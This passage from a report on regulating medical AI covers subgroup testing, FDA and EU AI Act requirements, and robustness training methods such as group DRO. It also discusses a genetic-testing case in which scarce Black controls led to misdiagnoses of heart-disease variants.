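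A better stop rule starts from the consequences for patients. Suppose the hospital decides that sensitivity must be at least 80%. If the software flags 87 of 100 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 92%, so the true sensitivity could be below 80% and the software should stay in silent mode. If it flags 174 of 200, the same rate, the interval narrows to 82% to 91% and the software passes. A hospital that sees 20 such patients a week can collect 200 in ten weeks, but collecting 200 from a group that makes up a tenth of these patients would take almost two years.

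Too many false alarms should also stop deployment. At one of the London screening services, the mammography system recalled 750 more women in every 10,000 than the first human readers did, which would be a good reason not to use it at its 2016 threshold. The system still ranked cases well, so the clinics could test a higher threshold on the next few months of patients.

A poor ranking is more serious, because no threshold gives both acceptable sensitivity and a tolerable number of alarms. If fine-tuning doesn't help, the hospital should reject the model. If the model fails only for one group, the hospital can exclude that group, provided staff can reliably avoid using the software on its members.

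### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI device. The FDA recommends that companies plan to analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, test site and equipment, such as the brand of camera, and, where relevant, by the user's skill. It explains that good results in some groups can hide poor results in others. It adds that poor performance in a group could make a device unsafe for that group, which may affect the range of patients the device is for.

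Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

The recommendation on small groups is weaker. If a company makes a specific claim about performance in a subgroup, its study should include enough people from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, it need only try to include "reasonable numbers", so a company can avoid the stricter test by making no specific subgroup claims.

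The FDA also wants companies to explain how both their training and test data represent the intended patients, but it doesn't require a set share of any patient group. It says representative training data help a model work across the intended population, but warns that a model can learn quirks of its dataset even when the data are representative, as the hip-fracture model apparently did. That warning is a good argument for testing the finished device whatever its training data contain.

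The agency uses the term *data drift* for changes in a device's inputs that may affect its performance without users noticing. It recommends a monitoring plan that covers changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data and how people use the device. The plan should also explain how the company will correct problems and inform users.

Whether a company must submit such a plan depends on its route to market. Most devices take the *510(k)* route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for these devices. It may require one for a new type of device, and it can make one a condition of approval for devices that go through its strictest review. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual fall in accuracy may never be recognized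 as any of these.

None of this is legally binding, and the final guidance won't be either. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finalising the guidance a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The agency's guidance on pulse oximeters is on the second-tier list.

### Generative AI and the shift towards monitoring

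Generative AI is harder to test because people can ask it almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy change.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper, in which the FDA compares evaluating a device to assessing a doctor, whom nobody can examine on every possible case. Companies would first run the device through standard tests in up to ten areas, including performance across subgroups such as people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using methods that range from past patient records to silent running to a prospective clinical study. Riskier devices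 would need stronger evidence.

The company would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model it runs on), according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The foundation model's developer could choose to give the FDA confidential information about the model, including where its training data came from. This system would be close to the pure form of the performance view, since it would require results but not disclosure of the foundation model's data.

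The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring after sale. A company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy with an interest in the outcome because it helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product in one population, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before it earns anything.

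Monitoring catches failures that no one could have predicted, but the first patients to use the device would bear more of the risk, and those in small groups would face it longest. The hospital that needed ten weeks to test its X-ray software overall would need almost two years to reach the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. Staff would be acting on the software's results in the meantime.

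### How much companies publish

Hospitals can use subgroup results only if they can see them, and several audits have found that companies publish few. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 AI devices that reached the US market between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 used the 510(k) route, on which the FDA rarely requires a monitoring plan. The audit counted how many devices had public information on each of the following:

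- the size of the study sample: 323 devices (46.7%);
- the location of the study sites: 127 (18.4%);
- any assessment of bias: 60 (8.7%);
- the demographic characteristics of the patients: 31 (4.5%).

Among devices for which companies reported the number of sites, the median was four. So at least 64 devices, about 9% of the total, had more than the three sites the FDA now suggests, though some of those sites may have been outside the US.

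These figures cover what companies made public. The FDA may have seen subgroup results that were never published, and all these devices came before the 2025 draft. But a hospital choosing a product has to rely on public information.

Published research fills only part of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) examined 545 validation studies of radiology products. Of these, 392 reported how many patients they had by age, sex, or race or ethnicity, but only 77 of those also gave results for those groups. The other 315 research teams had already recorded at least one of these traits, so a rule requiring a breakdown would have added little work, although many of the groups may have been too small for precise results. Lunit's chest X-ray software was the most studied product, and 16 of the 34 studies of it gave results for at least one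 subgroup.

Evidence about benefits to patients is even scarcer. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), only 34 of the 1,357 devices had registered trials. Most of those trials were run at single academic centres or in well-funded health systems, so they provide little evidence of how the devices perform in rural clinics or community hospitals.

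The same problem exists in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) covers 20 products approved there. None had published results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital, and three had results by make of scanner. One of these three, a system for finding lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on one make and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the make. A hospital would want to know about this kind of within-group change before buying, and a table of patients' ages and ethnicities would not reveal it.

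### What a pass leaves open

A good test result may not hold for groups or sites outside the test. Lunit's software could pass every test on adults and still mistake an infant's thymus for disease. Companies often leave pregnant women out of tests of imaging and heart-monitoring devices, yet doctors may use the same devices in obstetric emergencies. An evaluation requirement has the same weakness as a rule on training data composition, because both depend on someone naming the right groups in advance.

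Supporters reply that local validation reduces the dependence on that list. A hospital that treats infants will include them when it tests software on all the patients the software would be used for, even if no regulator thought to mention them. This works for groups that are common at the hospital. But a hospital that sees three infants a month will learn almost nothing about how the software performs on them, and an average over all its patients won't show their results.

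Companies also have some freedom to choose where they test. Van Calster and colleagues object to scientific journals requiring an external validation with every new model, because researchers may report a favourable result from a single setting. A regulator that accepted any external test would create the same temptation. Requiring tests at several sites, and a written plan before testing begins, makes it harder to pick a flattering result.

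Monitoring can also mislead, because using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of kidney failure, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Ten patients develop kidney failure instead of 20, so the model appears to have overstated the risk twofold, even though its predictions prompted the treatment. If the hospital then adjusts the model to predict 10%, doctors may stop treating similar patients. Repeating a test on stored cases from before deployment avoids this problem, but it can't detect how the hospital's patients have changed since. A hospital therefore needs to track the model's inputs and the patients' treatments as well as their outcomes.

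### When a model fails

Testing a model doesn't improve it. If X-ray software works for adults and fails for infants, a hospital can protect infants by not using it on them, but then they get none of its benefits.

One reply is that a developer loses sales if its product fails, and so has a reason to improve it, provided regulators and hospitals reject products that fail. But the developer may instead just state on the label that the product is not for use in that group, as it may under a composition rule.

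Another reply is that hospitals can often adjust a model that fails. *From bedside to bench* (2026) lists updating, recalibration and separate versions for particular populations as options. Youssef and colleagues say that even a little local data, collected over a short period, can be valuable for adapting a model. They note that after criticism of its widely used sepsis model, the software company Epic announced it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

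Under the FDA's system of *predetermined change control plans*, a company can describe future changes to a model in its original application. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Each adjusted version still needs a new test, and a small hospital may not have the staff to run one. Youssef and colleagues expect hospitals to borrow methods from the software industry, where companies routinely monitor and retrain large numbers of models.

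How much adjustment helps depends on why the model failed. Recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low, as with EuroSCORE, but it can't teach a model to tell a thymus from a tumour. For that, the developer needs X-rays of infants with and without disease, so meeting the evaluation requirement again means collecting data from the missing group. A children's hospital may have enough of these X-rays to do the fine-tuning itself, but a general hospital that sees three infants a month has to wait for someone else to do it.

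## The case for requiring robustness to change

A hospital can test software only on conditions it has already met. Nobody can collect images from a scanner that no company has built yet, or test a COVID-19 model on vaccinated patients before a vaccine exists. Some people therefore want the law to require systems to keep working when conditions change, or to fail safely if they can't.

Such a requirement needs a set U of conditions, such as scanners, hospitals or mixes of patients, and a limit r on the system's error in the worst of them:

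largest error over all conditions in U ≤ r

Software with an error rate of 4% at nine hospitals and 24% at a tenth averages 6%, but it would fail a limit of 10% at every hospital. The requirement amounts to an ordinary test if U contains only the conditions in the development data, and no product can meet it if U contains every conceivable condition. Someone has to decide which conditions to include, and the main law on the subject doesn't specify them.

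### What Article 15 leaves undefined

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets requirements for high-risk systems. Under paragraph 1, they must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. Under paragraph 4, they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

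The article gives no measure of robustness, no pass mark and no list of changes that a system must withstand. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to "encourage" others to develop methods of measurement. The article doesn't mention new hospitals or equipment. A new scanner is arguably not an error, a fault or an inconsistency, though the duty to perform consistently probably covers it. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, take the article to mean that developers of medical AI should validate their systems across institutions, devices, patient populations and clinical workflows. Their reading is sensible, but a developer who did less could point out that the article uses none of those words.

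Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must survive. For chest X-ray software, the requirement might be that sensitivity for fluid around the lungs must stay within three percentage points of its normal level across five named scanner models, a stated range of radiation doses and all patients aged 19 and over. An inspector could check whether the software meets that requirement, and could also see that the requirement doesn't cover infants.

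Technical standards are supposed to supply such answers. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted one international standard on robustness, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under *any* circumstances, which no product can do. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, is due to cover accuracy and robustness. However, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that it will mostly prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to developers, because European standards bodies usually avoid questions of value. Tamponi and colleagues would add standards for each field that name the relevant risks and recommend tests for them.

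### Updating a device within agreed limits

A system can also cope with change if its maker updates it quickly. In the US, a predetermined change control plan lets a company do this without a new application for each update. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
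- The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks.

If a modified version fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company should not release it. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts.

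The 2024 text gives hypothetical examples of the limits. A company that sells software for checking feeding tubes on X-rays can retrain it and extend it to new X-ray machines if the plan specified both changes. Skin-lesion software can move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but a thermal camera that the plan didn't mention would need a new application. A plan can also allow different versions for different hospitals.

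With a suitable plan, the maker of a mammography system could add a new machine once images from it were available. But the FDA would generally require a new application to extend a device to patients outside its intended population, so a company couldn't use a plan to adapt adult X-ray software for infants. The agency also wants the new training and test data to represent the intended patients and settings, so using a plan already involves a mild rule on the composition of the data.

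The EU has a similar arrangement. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), under both systems a manufacturer can document planned changes to a device in advance and then let it adapt as described, provided it stays safe and effective.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans. The research team included staff from Fibresolve's maker. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing test result. If that result is missing, the software falls back on version 1, much like the backup plans that Article 15 suggests.

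The team ran both versions on 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Those gains could be due to chance, but the plan only required version 2 to be no more than 10 percentage points worse. The scans came from 23 scanner models, which is some evidence that the software tolerates different equipment. However, the company had already tested version 1 on these same patients, who came from two US centres and were 86% White. The test therefore showed that the update did no harm under the old conditions, but not how either version would perform at another hospital.

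Some developers now use one AI model to score another's outputs, and those scores may determine which update they choose. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends an independent clinical evaluation of such updates and points out that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI doesn't specify what evidence they need.

### Training for the worst-served group

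Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, so the largest group has the most influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, is the best-known form of group-robust training. It minimises the largest loss in any subgroup. If R_g(θ) is the loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, the objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

In practice, the developer gives each group a weight w_g and alternates between two steps. The first increases the weights of the groups with the highest losses:

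new w_g = w_g · exp(η · loss_g) / Σ_h w_h · exp(η · loss_h)

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups and keeps the weights adding up to 1. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. The second step adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

Take two groups with equal starting weights, losses of 0.05 and 0.20, and η = 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
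| Loss | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| exp(η · loss) | 1.051 | 1.221 |
| Weight × exp(η · loss) | 0.526 | 0.611 |
| New weight, after dividing by 1.136 | 0.463 | 0.537 |

If neither loss changed, group B's weight would reach 0.82 after ten steps. In ordinary training on a dataset that is 90% group A, it would stay at 0.10.

The objective provides a guarantee about overall error, because an average can't exceed its largest component. If the highest error in any group is 12%, the overall error is at most 12% however the mix of patients changes. If group DRO changed the earlier model's error from 5% to 8% in group A and from 20% to 12% in group B, the overall error at a hospital with equal numbers from each group would fall from 12.5% to 10%. With the original 90/10 mix, it would rise from 6.5% to 8.4%, because most patients are in group A, whose error increased.

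The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of groups. If a new hospital records disease differently and the error in group B jumps, the 12% ceiling no longer holds.

Group DRO also needs examples from every group, each labelled with its group. If the data include no infants, infants can't affect the maximum. Having only a few examples can also mislead the method, because a large model can memorise 100 images. The group's training loss then drops to almost zero and its weight shrinks, even though the model still fails on new patients from that group. And if most of a group's loss is the δ of the scaling law, which more data of the same kind can't reduce, the method keeps shifting weight to that group and makes the model worse for the others.

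### Ignoring clues that change between hospitals

*Invariant learning* targets some within-group changes. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a diagnosis. The developer trains on data from several hospitals and looks for a Φ for which the same w is the best possible classifier at every hospital.

Suppose one hospital uses portable X-ray machines only for very sick patients, and 40% of the X-rays from those machines show pneumonia. At another hospital, 10% do. The best classifier for the first hospital would give more weight to the machine type than the best classifier for the second. A cloudy patch of lung, however, means pneumonia 70% of the time at both hospitals. Invariant training therefore pushes the model to ignore the machine type and rely on the cloudy patch. It aims to prevent failures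 like that of the hip-fracture model that seemed to rely on the scanner and the priority of the order.

The technique can detect an unreliable clue only if the clue's meaning varies within the training data. If both hospitals reserve portable machines for their sickest patients, the type of machine looks like as dependable a clue as the cloudy patch. So the technique still depends on what the dataset contains, although the variety of hospitals matters more than the number of patients from each group.

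### Removing demographic information

Models can often predict a patient's age, sex or race from an X-ray, and may use that trait as a shortcut to a diagnosis. To counter this, developers can train a second network, the *adversary*, to predict the trait from the main model's internal features. They then train the main model to diagnose disease while making the adversary's predictions as poor as possible. A simpler approach is to alter the training images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this made race and other traits harder for AI to detect and improved fairness.

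Some patient traits are relevant to diagnosis, though. What counts as a normal thymus or heart depends on age, so removing all information about age from a chest X-ray model would make errors like those in the Korean study harder to correct.

### Declining unfamiliar cases

A system can also abstain, passing the case to a doctor instead of giving a result. In one method, the system abstains when the features it computes from an image are more than a set distance from those of the training images. The diagnostic score is a poor indicator of whether an image resembles the training images. Lunit's software, for example, gave a high score to the infant thymus that it mistook for disease.

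Suppose a filter declines 95% of infant X-rays and 2% of adult ones. Out of 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them from infants, it would decline 19 infant X-rays and about 20 adult ones. Doctors would read those 39 or so without the software's help, and the software would still process one infant X-ray.

Abstention has an advantage over composition rules and group-robust training because nobody has to list infants as a group in advance. But it works only if the change is visible in the input. A filter would probably have let through the COVID-19 model's outdated predictions, because vaccines changed patients' risk of dying more than they changed the inputs. Like excluding a group, abstention also leaves patients without the software's benefits when it withholds their predictions.

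### How debiased models performed at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran the largest medical test of these techniques in this report. They used six public chest X-ray datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam, with about 854,000 images. They trained 3,456 models on the largest dataset, from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods included ordinary training, rebalancing the data, group DRO and two kinds of adversarial training. For most tasks, they measured fairness as the gap between two groups' false negative rates.

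Debiasing worked well on new patients from the Boston dataset. Ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training closed this gap with little change in AUC. Debiasing had side effects on some tasks. In identifying X-rays with no disease, for example, fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

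The team then applied the models to the other five datasets. Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairest models in Boston tended to be among the least fair elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the correlation was negative in five, weakly positive in three, and at least 0.5 in the other eight. The Boston fairness ranking was therefore of some use, but a regulator who saw only the Boston results couldn't have known which combinations would be similarly ranked elsewhere.

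A model's fairness can disappear when it is used at a new site. At Stanford, one model trained on Stanford data wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a significant gap. Balancing the sexes in the Stanford data would not necessarily have prevented this within-group change.

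The results also give some support to robustness training. Yang and colleagues took the version of each method that was fairest in Boston and compared it with the fairest model they could have picked had they seen the new data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and grouping, adversarial removal of demographic information came closest to that model on average. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A developer could reasonably use either finding, but neither is guaranteed to hold at the next hospital. A gap can also shrink because the better-served group does worse, an effect known as *levelling down*.

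All the models used DenseNet-121, an older image network, so the ranking of methods may not hold for newer systems. The contrast between a stable AUC and unstable decisions may be more general, since it also appeared in the British breast-screening study.

### When several parts of the data change at once

An earlier project at Google helps explain why a model that is fair in one setting can be unfair in another. *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift* (Schrouff, 2022) summarises two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a model to recognise 27 categories of skin condition using photographs, age and sex from a US remote dermatology service. Its performance differed by at most about 1% between age groups. At skin cancer clinics in Australia and a remote service in Colombia, the difference was about 16% to 21%. The model still worked well for younger patients, but its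 performance fell steadily as patients' age increased.

The second model predicted which intensive care patients would have a long stay. It was unfair to some age groups from the start, so the researchers corrected its predictions. The correction worked in the general units that supplied the training data, but it made fairness slightly worse in specialist heart units of the same hospital system.

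To see why a correction can fail, let A stand for age and sex, Y for the disease and X for the photograph. The data at any site have the distribution

P(A, Y, X) = P(A) · P(Y|A) · P(X|Y, A)

The three factors are the mix of patients, how common each disease is in each kind of patient, and what the disease looks like in them. A correction usually handles a change in one factor and assumes that the others stay the same. For instance, reweighting patients by age corrects for a change in the mix of patients but not for a different camera. One method the team considered requires the prevalence of the disease to stay the same. In the skin experiment, all three factors changed, and the team found no method designed for that situation.

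The full paper, *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, proposes *conditional independence tests* to find out what has changed. For the last factor, the test checks whether knowing the site helps to predict what a photograph looks like once the disease, age and sex are known. If it does, the appearance of the disease, or the way clinics photograph it, differs between sites. The tests require data from the new site, so they can guide a repair but can't certify a model for a hospital that has supplied no data. Schrouff's suggestions include keeping a separately tuned model for each setting, monitoring continuously and choosing lower-risk tasks.

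### What a guarantee can cover

A robustness guarantee covers only the changes in U, so the developer and regulator still have to anticipate what might go wrong, as they do under the other two kinds of rule. Critics can fairly ask what requiring such a guarantee would add.

Supporters can answer that a range of conditions is easier to foresee than a list of groups, and that developers can simulate some of those conditions. They can add noise to images, blur them or mimic a lower radiation dose without recruiting new patients. Simulation works better for differences in equipment than for differences in anatomy. Software can make an adult X-ray grainier, but shrinking the image doesn't reproduce features of infant anatomy such as a large thymus.

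Generative AI may extend what developers can simulate. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators, to create synthetic medical images for conditions and groups with few real examples. Classifiers became fairer under shift. With this technique, a developer might need fewer real examples of each group, which is a good reply to the objection that group methods need many. But the generator has to learn what a group looks like from real images, so it can't make up for the absence of a group that nobody has photographed or scanned.

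A regulator also has to check the guarantee. Unless a mathematical bound applies, as group DRO's does to changes in the mix of groups, this means testing the product under the conditions in U or a simulation of them. In practice, a robustness requirement then becomes an evaluation requirement that covers more conditions and needs test data for each one.

Abstention is easier to check than accuracy because the hospital needs only unfamiliar images, not a confirmed diagnosis for each. A general hospital that sees three infants a month has about 30 infant X-rays from the past ten months. If the software correctly declines all 30, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate on such images runs from about 88% to 100%.

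## Genetic tests: harm traced to a missing population

A laboratory that reads a patient's DNA finds many differences from the standard human sequence. Most of these differences, called *variants*, are harmless. To decide whether a variant causes disease, the laboratory checks how often it occurs in other people, so its conclusion depends on who those people are. In the mid-2000s, a Boston laboratory told several Black patients that harmless variants were the likely cause of their heart disease, because the research it relied on had included too few Black people. Specialists made this mistake without a machine-learning model, but it is the clearest medical case of a failure that more representative data would have prevented.

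### How a laboratory decides that a variant causes disease

The patients had, or might have had, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. It affects about 1 person in 500 and is best known for killing young athletes, although some people with it have no symptoms. Doctors can find a variant that causes it in more than a third of patients, and then test those patients' relatives for the same variant.

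*Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers first linked particular variants to the disease. They read a handful of genes in a group of patients, then looked for the same variants in *controls*, unrelated people without the disease. A variant that turned up in a patient but in none of the controls looked dangerous. Some teams also checked patients' families or tested the variant's effects in the laboratory.

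A common variant can't be the main cause of a rare disease. Suppose 2% of people carry a variant and 0.2% have the disease. Even if every patient carried the variant, nine out of ten carriers would not have the disease. But if a variant is common in Black people and almost absent in white people, it will look extremely rare in an all-white control group.

US professional bodies turned this reasoning into guidelines in 2015. As Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, a frequency above 5% is normally enough on its own to classify a variant as benign. A 2018 revision applies that threshold to any continental population with data on at least 2,000 copies of the gene (1,000 people, for most genes). A lower frequency is still strong evidence that a variant is benign if it is too high for the disease. Absence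 from a large control group counts as evidence that the variant is pathogenic, or disease-causing.

### The patients who got the wrong result

Manrai and colleagues took 94 variants that an expert database had linked to the disease and looked for them in data from the Exome Sequencing Project, which had sequenced the genes of 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Far more people carried the variants than could have had the disease. Five variants accounted for about three-quarters of the carriers, and all five were more common in Black Americans. About 27% of Black Americans carried the most common one. Even if every Black American with the disease had carried it, fewer than 1% of its Black carriers would have had the disease.

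The team then searched the Boston laboratory's records. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients received reports that classed one of two variants as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Five were of African ancestry, and the records gave no ancestry for the other two. The youngest were 15 and 16. In five of the seven reports, the variant was the most serious finding. Six more patients received reports that listed one of the variants as uncertain or debated. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

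Most of the 13 patients already had a clinical diagnosis, so the larger danger was to their families. Relatives who carry a variant wrongly identified as the cause may face years of heart checks and advice to give up sport, while those without it may stop having checks even though they could have inherited the real cause. In a patient whose diagnosis is unclear, a false result can also make an implanted defibrillator seem more worthwhile than it is. The records don't show which of these harms occurred, or whether anyone contacted the families again. They also come from a single laboratory, so the total number of patients affected is unknown.

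### How few Black controls would have exposed the error

The studies that first reported that the two variants cause disease had 85 and 100 controls, and neither explicitly included people of African ancestry. One study recruited its patients in France. Most were of European origin, but one of its researchers confirmed to Manrai and colleagues that some had African ancestry. If the controls were nearly all European, a harmless African variant could easily appear among the patients but not among the controls.

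The chance of such a miss is easy to calculate. If a share c of a population carries a variant, the probability that a random sample of n people contains no carriers is

(1 − c)^n

The table applies this to a variant with c = 2% and to G278E, the variant from the French study. About 3.1% of Black Americans carry G278E, compared with 0.024% of white Americans.

| People sampled | Chance of a miss, c = 2% | G278E, Black controls | G278E, white controls |
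|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 21% | 99% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% | 98% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.2% | 95% |

Adding more white controls would have been a poor substitute for including Black controls. A study would need about 10,000 white controls to have the same chance of finding a G278E carrier as it would with 77 Black controls, and one carrier in 10,000 people would still make the variant look rare.

Manrai and colleagues simulated mixed control groups and found that a group of 200 people, only 10% of them Black, would have had about a 50% chance of exposing the error. The formula gives nearly the same answer, a 47% chance from the 20 Black participants alone.

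The result favours including enough people from each group over matching the population's proportions. Black patients made up 8% of the people the Boston laboratory tested. A control group of 100 with the same proportion would have included eight Black people and still missed G278E about three times in four.

A regulator could use the formula to set a minimum sample size in advance. For a 95% chance of including at least one carrier, a sample needs roughly 3/c people from the group, where c is the share of the group that carries the variant. That is 149 people for a variant carried by 2% of the group and about 3,000 for one carried by 0.1%. An inspector can't calculate such a minimum in advance for an image classifier.

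These figures are slightly optimistic because they rest on the assumption that finding one carrier among the controls is enough to show a variant is harmless. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy can cause no symptoms, so one apparently healthy carrier is weak evidence, and a good estimate of the variant's frequency requires more people.

Expert guidelines already contained a kind of composition rule. They recommended controls of the same ancestry as the patients, and 100 controls met the accepted minimum. This helped little when a mostly European group of patients included a few people of African ancestry. Manrai and colleagues argue that evidence from *any* ancestry should be acceptable grounds for ruling a variant harmless, and that insisting on matched controls can delay a correction.

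### What larger databases have corrected

Sharo and colleagues tested whether the correction has worked more widely. They counted how many of 2,504 adults from around the world, all healthy enough to sign a consent form, had genomes that implied a serious metabolic disorder. These disorders affect about 1 newborn in 3,200, so the expected number was less than one, and nearly every extra case pointed to a misclassified variant.

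People of African ancestry were significantly more likely to get a false result with the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), one of the two main variant databases. The difference was no longer significant once the team removed common variants, as the newer guidelines require. Removing variants also leaves fewer cases to compare, so a smaller difference could remain. But false results fell over six years in both HGMD and its public counterpart, ClinVar, and the team credits much of the improvement to the guidelines and more diverse frequency data.

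The largest of these frequency databases is gnomAD. Its fourth version covers 807,162 people, about 138,000 of whom have non-European ancestry (gnomAD, 2023). The share of Europeans rose because the new data included 416,555 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The new version is better for finding harmless variants, even though it would score worse under a rule about proportions, because the chance of missing a variant depends on how many people from a group are in the database, not on their share of it.

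Data for a broad group can still hide how common a variant is in DNA of one ancestry. Many African Americans have some European ancestors, so a frequency for the whole group averages over stretches of DNA with African and European ancestry. If a variant has a frequency of 6% on African stretches and zero on European ones, and a fifth of the group's DNA is European, the average is 4.8%, just under the threshold for automatically classifying the variant as benign. gnomAD (2024) now publishes separate frequencies for the two ancestries.

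Having the data is also not enough if nobody reviews the old classifications. The Exome Sequencing Project released its frequencies in 2012, yet HGMD still listed four of the five heart variants as disease-causing in 2016. *Reinterpretation of common pathogenic variants in ClinVar* re-examined 217 supposedly pathogenic variants with a frequency above 0.5% in at least one ancestry, and downgraded 87 of them (40%). Sharo and colleagues point out that developers use these same databases to train programs that predict a variant's effects, so a wrong label can also influence how laboratories classify new variants.

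Frequency can also mislead in the other direction. *Specification of frequency criteria for secondary findings genes* notes that a few disease-causing variants are more common than 5%, while for many other diseases a 5% threshold is far too high, and it recommends a separate threshold for each disease. Some specialists hesitate to rely on frequency alone. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft successor to the 2015 guidelines. For two variants that barely qualified as "likely benign" on population data alone, 42% and 23% of the specialists disagreed with the result. Only 4% disagreed where the population evidence was stronger.

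Uncertain results remain a problem. In *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels*, Farooqi, Ricker and colleagues (2026) report that earlier studies found more uncertain results in other racial and ethnic groups than in non-Hispanic white patients. They attribute the difference to those groups' under-representation in population databases.

### Why sampling the population worked

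The missing fact was a frequency, which anyone can learn by sampling the population and counting. The people sampled needn't be patients, and no doctor has to label their data with a diagnosis, so they are much cheaper to recruit than, say, infants with confirmed lung disease.

Once a database shows that 3% of Black Americans carry G278E, laboratories everywhere can use that figure. A new scanner or a new way of recording disease doesn't alter anyone's DNA, so there was little change within each group. Reclassifying the variant as harmless for Black patients also doesn't make the test less accurate for white patients.

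A rule requiring evaluation would have needed data from the same people. Finding out that a laboratory wrongly flags Black patients requires checking its list of pathogenic variants against healthy Black volunteers, as Sharo and colleagues did with their 2,504 adults. In this case, the same data can also be used to correct the error.

### Polygenic scores

Many common conditions have no single genetic cause. Thousands of variants each raise or lower the risk slightly, and a *polygenic score* adds up their effects:

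score = Σ β_j · x_j

Here x_j is the number of copies of variant j a person has (0, 1 or 2), and β_j is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate these effects in *genome-wide association studies*, which compare the DNA and health of very large numbers of people. They usually measure a score's accuracy by how much of the variation in a trait it explains.

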